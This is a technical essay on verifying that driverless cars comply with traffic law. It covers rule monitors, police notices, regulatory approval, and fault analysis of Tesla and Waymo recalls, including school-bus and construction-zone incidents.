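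Jian and colleagues report that experts verified all the monitoring results and found them accurate. They do not say who the experts were, whether the experts worked independently or how they handled disagreements. If the experts reviewed only the violations the monitor reported, they could not have found any it missed.

Virtual traffic made the monitor's task easier because the simulation provides the exact position of each pedestrian. In real traffic, the monitor would have to rely on sensors. The test is therefore better evidence about the legal requirements than about how the monitor would perform on a busy street.

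Jian and colleagues suggest that many of the systems treat other road users as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. This would explain why a car might drive safely through a gap in front of an ambulance. But the monitor tracks only movements, and a car that failed to recognise the ambulance might have moved in the same way.

### Police notices as outside evidence

Police officers judge a car's driving without having seen the developer's map or formulas, so their judgments are useful for checking both. Until recently, California exempted driverless cars from traffic tickets. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains that since 1 July 2026, a state law called AB 1777 has allowed police to give a "notice of noncompliance" to the company that operates the car.

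For each notice, the company can replay the car's log through its monitor and compare the results.

| | The monitor reports a violation | The monitor reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Police issue a notice** | The car probably broke the law | The map, the rule, the perception data or the officer is wrong |
| **Police issue no notice** | Nobody saw it, or it is a false alarm | The drive was lawful, or everyone missed the violation |

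Cases in the top right cell are the most useful for correcting the model, because someone outside the company found a disagreement that the company's own tests missed. But a notice is only an officer's opinion, so the company should show the drive to a lawyer before it changes a rule.

The number of notices is a poor measure of how often cars break the law, because it also depends on where officers are and what they choose to pursue. If notices double in a year, the cars may be driving worse, the fleet may have doubled, or the police may have become used to the new procedure.

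AB 1777 also requires the map model to change quickly. According to Sierra Daily News, emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if they are already inside. The state can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate such a zone. No sign or road marking shows the zone, so a car that relied only on its cameras could not obey the rule.

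### What approval authorities ask for

Regulators also examine automated vehicles before they go into service. Their rules require the vehicles to comply with traffic law but leave the manufacturer to translate that law into a form software can use.

| Legal instrument | What the vehicle must do | How it deals with local differences |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation | The manufacturer has to adapt the system to each country |
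| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation | Member states keep control over where the vehicles may operate |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Travel with an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction | An authorisation specifies locations and circumstances |
| German Road Traffic Act | Comply without a driver's help with the rules that apply to drivers | State authorities approve each operating area |

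China's government has begun with pilots of conditionally automated cars, which Jian and colleagues describe as part of regulators' effort to catch up. The first approvals, in December 2025, were for particular car models on designated roads. A company in such a pilot needs to formalise only the rules and posted limits of those roads, a much smaller task than formalising a whole country's traffic law.

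The EU regulation has the most detailed evidence requirements. The manufacturer must document its safety concept, submit to an audit of its safety management, and pass tests on a track and on public roads. If it uses simulation, it must show that the simulation is credible. After approval, it must report on the vehicles in service. These requirements can reveal a car that drives badly in a tested situation, but they include no official formulas, so two manufacturers can pass with different readings of the same provision.

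The British standard accepts that an automated vehicle will sometimes break a rule, so the monitor's error rate matters. In the stop-sign example above, the monitor flagged 12 per cent of drives, although the estimated true rate was 7.8 per cent. If a regulator set the limit at 10 per cent, the vehicle would fail based on the monitor's figure but pass based on the estimated true rate.

California's standard is even broader. According to Inside Global Tech, a company must test its system enough to satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define. The DMV can later revoke a permit if it finds an "imminent hazard".

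### Was the map, the rule, the perception or the planning at fault?

A car may break the law because its map is wrong, the written rule is wrong, it failed to recognise something, or it planned badly with correct information. News reports rarely distinguish these causes, but US recall filings sometimes do, because manufacturers have to describe the defect and the remedy in them.

**Tesla's rolling stops.** In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops. According to its recall report, a car did this only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), visibility was good, no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were near the junction, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

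This is the clearest case of a wrong rule. The car did what its designers had specified, but the law requires a complete stop even when the junction is empty. The report describes no map error or perception failure. A monitor that used Tesla's conditions as its rule would have flagged no violation in any of these drives. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function and removed it with a software update.

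**Waymo and school buses.** US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained why in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on to make room. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from ranking making room above staying stopped.

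Two sensible aims conflicted, and the software prioritised the wrong one. The filing identifies no map error, and the cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop or begin stopping. Waymo does not say that it writes either aim as a formula, so this is not evidence of an error in a formal model. But the same conflict could occur in a formal model, and a search for conflicts might find it.

The conflict had apparently existed for some time, because the features that caused it were older than the August release. It became visible only when engineers changed the prediction software. Tests of the written rules would therefore need to include situations that the current software never produces.

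Much of the evidence that Waymo vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses came from outside the company. Waymo's own field monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September and led to no citation. Waymo later linked 12 citations to the fault. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). In November, an email from the agency to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), referred to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The 12 citations and 19 incidents are not directly comparable, because the district counted illegal passes whatever their cause.

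Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The remedy may not have fully corrected the wrong priority, or the wrong priority may have been only one of several causes of the violations.

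**Waymo and freeway construction zones.** In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly gave higher priority to avoiding other freeway hazards than to the construction zone "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

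The Phoenix problem appears to be one of perception, since the filing states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. For the Bay Area, the filing's "and/or" makes it unclear whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it but gave it too little weight. The remedy covers both possibilities and also slows a car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Better advance information might have helped, because a planned closure could have been in the map. A digital order for the roadworks might have alerted the cars to the closure even if they missed the signs. Waymo did introduce operational changes to identify planned zones better, but the filing does not describe what the maps contained that day, so we can't conclude that the map was at fault.

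Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but closed-lane incidents resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past police who were slowing the traffic. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that on 11 November the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, for both commercial service and driverless testing.

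The DMV said it restricted Waymo because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". This establishes a hazard but not its cause, and a regulator can keep cars away from road workers without knowing whether a camera or a ranking failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but at the end of November it was still working on a final remedy.

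| Incident | Map | Rule or priority | Perception | Prediction or planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, all-way stops | No fault reported | Rule contradicted the law | No fault reported | Followed the rule |
| Waymo, school buses | No fault reported | Wrong priority | No fault reported | Changed predictions exposed the conflict |
| Waymo, Phoenix closures | Unknown | No fault reported | Missed the signs | No fault reported |
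| Waymo, Bay Area closures | Unknown | Possibly a wrong priority | Possibly missed the zone | Unknown |

If a manufacturer's filing reports no fault, there may still be one, because the manufacturer writes the filing itself and may describe only the cause it has found and corrected.

Some filings do list the map as a cause. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists two faults that were both required for such a collision. The map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score". Waymo corrected both. If it had fixed only the first plausible cause, the other fault would have remained and could have combined with a different one later.

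### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo's second recall of November 2026 shows that a small difference in wording can matter. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and there was a collision after something temporarily hid the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

A rule writer could express the duty to obey a stop signal in two ways:

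G( signal_visible → stopped )

G( stop_signal → (stopped U released) )

The first formula requires the car to stand still while it can see the signal, so the duty ends when a lorry passes between the car and the officer. The second requires the car to wait until somebody releases it, even if the officer is out of sight. Waymo has not published its rule, so it is unclear whether its software made this mistake. Anyone who formalises the law on hand signals should test both versions in a scenario where the officer is hidden from the car.

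Under the second formula, the car waits forever if the officer finishes work and walks away without waving it on. The definition of "released" therefore has to include the case where the officer has left, and the car must be able to distinguish that case from one where the officer is hidden behind a lorry.

### From a violation back to the model

Each drive's log should record the versions of the map, the rules and the driving software, along with the thresholds and the trace. In the utility-pole recall, Waymo identified the affected cars by their software release and map update. Without these records, engineers may replay the drive on a corrected map and conclude that nothing was wrong.

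Suppose police issue a notice because a car drove past a school bus, but the monitor reported no violation. The engineers can replay the drive and replace one thing at a time:

1. Use the original versions, to confirm that the monitor again reports nothing.
2. Replace the map with a checked one. If a violation appears, the map hid it.
3. Replace the car's list of objects with one that a person has made from the video. If a violation appears now, perception was at fault.
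4. If there is still no violation, examine the formula and its predicates.

Suppose the fault is in a predicate. The law requires drivers to stop if the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, but the programmer wrote "and". This bus had its lights on, but its arm was broken. Changing "and" to "or" corrects the monitor but may not correct the car, because its planning software may use a different definition. The engineers therefore have to look for the cause of the driving error separately.

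The new predicate will also be true more often, which can expose other errors. Many US states exempt oncoming drivers on a divided highway from stopping. If the map doesn't record the central divider, the corrected monitor may flag lawful drivers on the other side. Before releasing the change, engineers should run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and send a sample of the changed verdicts to a lawyer.

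How much to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| A map element | Map consistency, comparison with the road and the order, simulations at that place |
| A predicate or threshold | Every rule that uses it, recorded drives, scenes on both sides of the threshold |
| A formula or priority | Searches for contradictions and conflicts, review of scenes by a lawyer |
| Prediction or planning software | Simulations and replayed drives, even though the rules are the same |
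| The law | Legal research, the formula and all the checks that depend on it |

The school-bus recall is a good reason to include the fourth row. Nothing in the filing suggests that the law, the map or the older feature had changed, so a company that rechecked only after changing a rule would have had no reason to recheck.

**When the law changes**, the new rule applies from a certain date, and the old one still governs earlier drives. Each formula therefore needs a start date, an end date and a territory. If a city lowers a limit from 50 to 40 km/h at midnight, driving there at 45 km/h was lawful at 23:58 but not at 00:03. An engineer who checks last year's recordings against this year's rules can find violations that never happened. Yu and colleagues organise their monitor so that related rules share triggers, which makes such updates easier but also means that an error in a shared trigger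 affects several rules.

After a correction, engineers need enough new encounters to show that it worked. Suppose a car used to pass one in every 500 stopped school buses illegally. Even if the correction had no effect, the car would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 encounters without a violation. A hundred lawful stops in the first week would therefore be almost no evidence that the correction worked. School holidays can delay the evidence further, because a fleet may drive millions of kilometres in summer without meeting a school bus on duty.

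### Violations that leave no trace

Crash statistics are a poor measure of compliance with traffic rules. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so neither would have added to its crash figures. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which can be true even if the cars also drive past stopped school buses.

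If the car and the monitor share a map with the wrong speed limit for a quiet street, the company will record thousands of trips there as lawful unless a police officer or a resident complains. Auditing a random sample of streets and drives would find some of the errors that nobody has reported.

Field data also contain very little about rules that seldom apply. Suppose a company's cars meet a railway crossing with a broken barrier once every 200,000 kilometres, and break the rule for such crossings one time in five. In a million kilometres, the fleet will meet about five of these crossings. If it meets exactly five, there is a 33 per cent chance that it obeys the rule at all of them and the company records no violations.

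A company sometimes loses evidence about a fault because it restricts its cars' routes. While Waymo's cars stay off the freeways, they cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so such incidents will stop whether or not anyone has found the cause. The same happens when a planner avoids unprotected left turns or a map excludes a difficult junction. These restrictions may be right for safety, but new evidence about how to keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes will have to come from simulation, a test track or drives with a human ready to take over.
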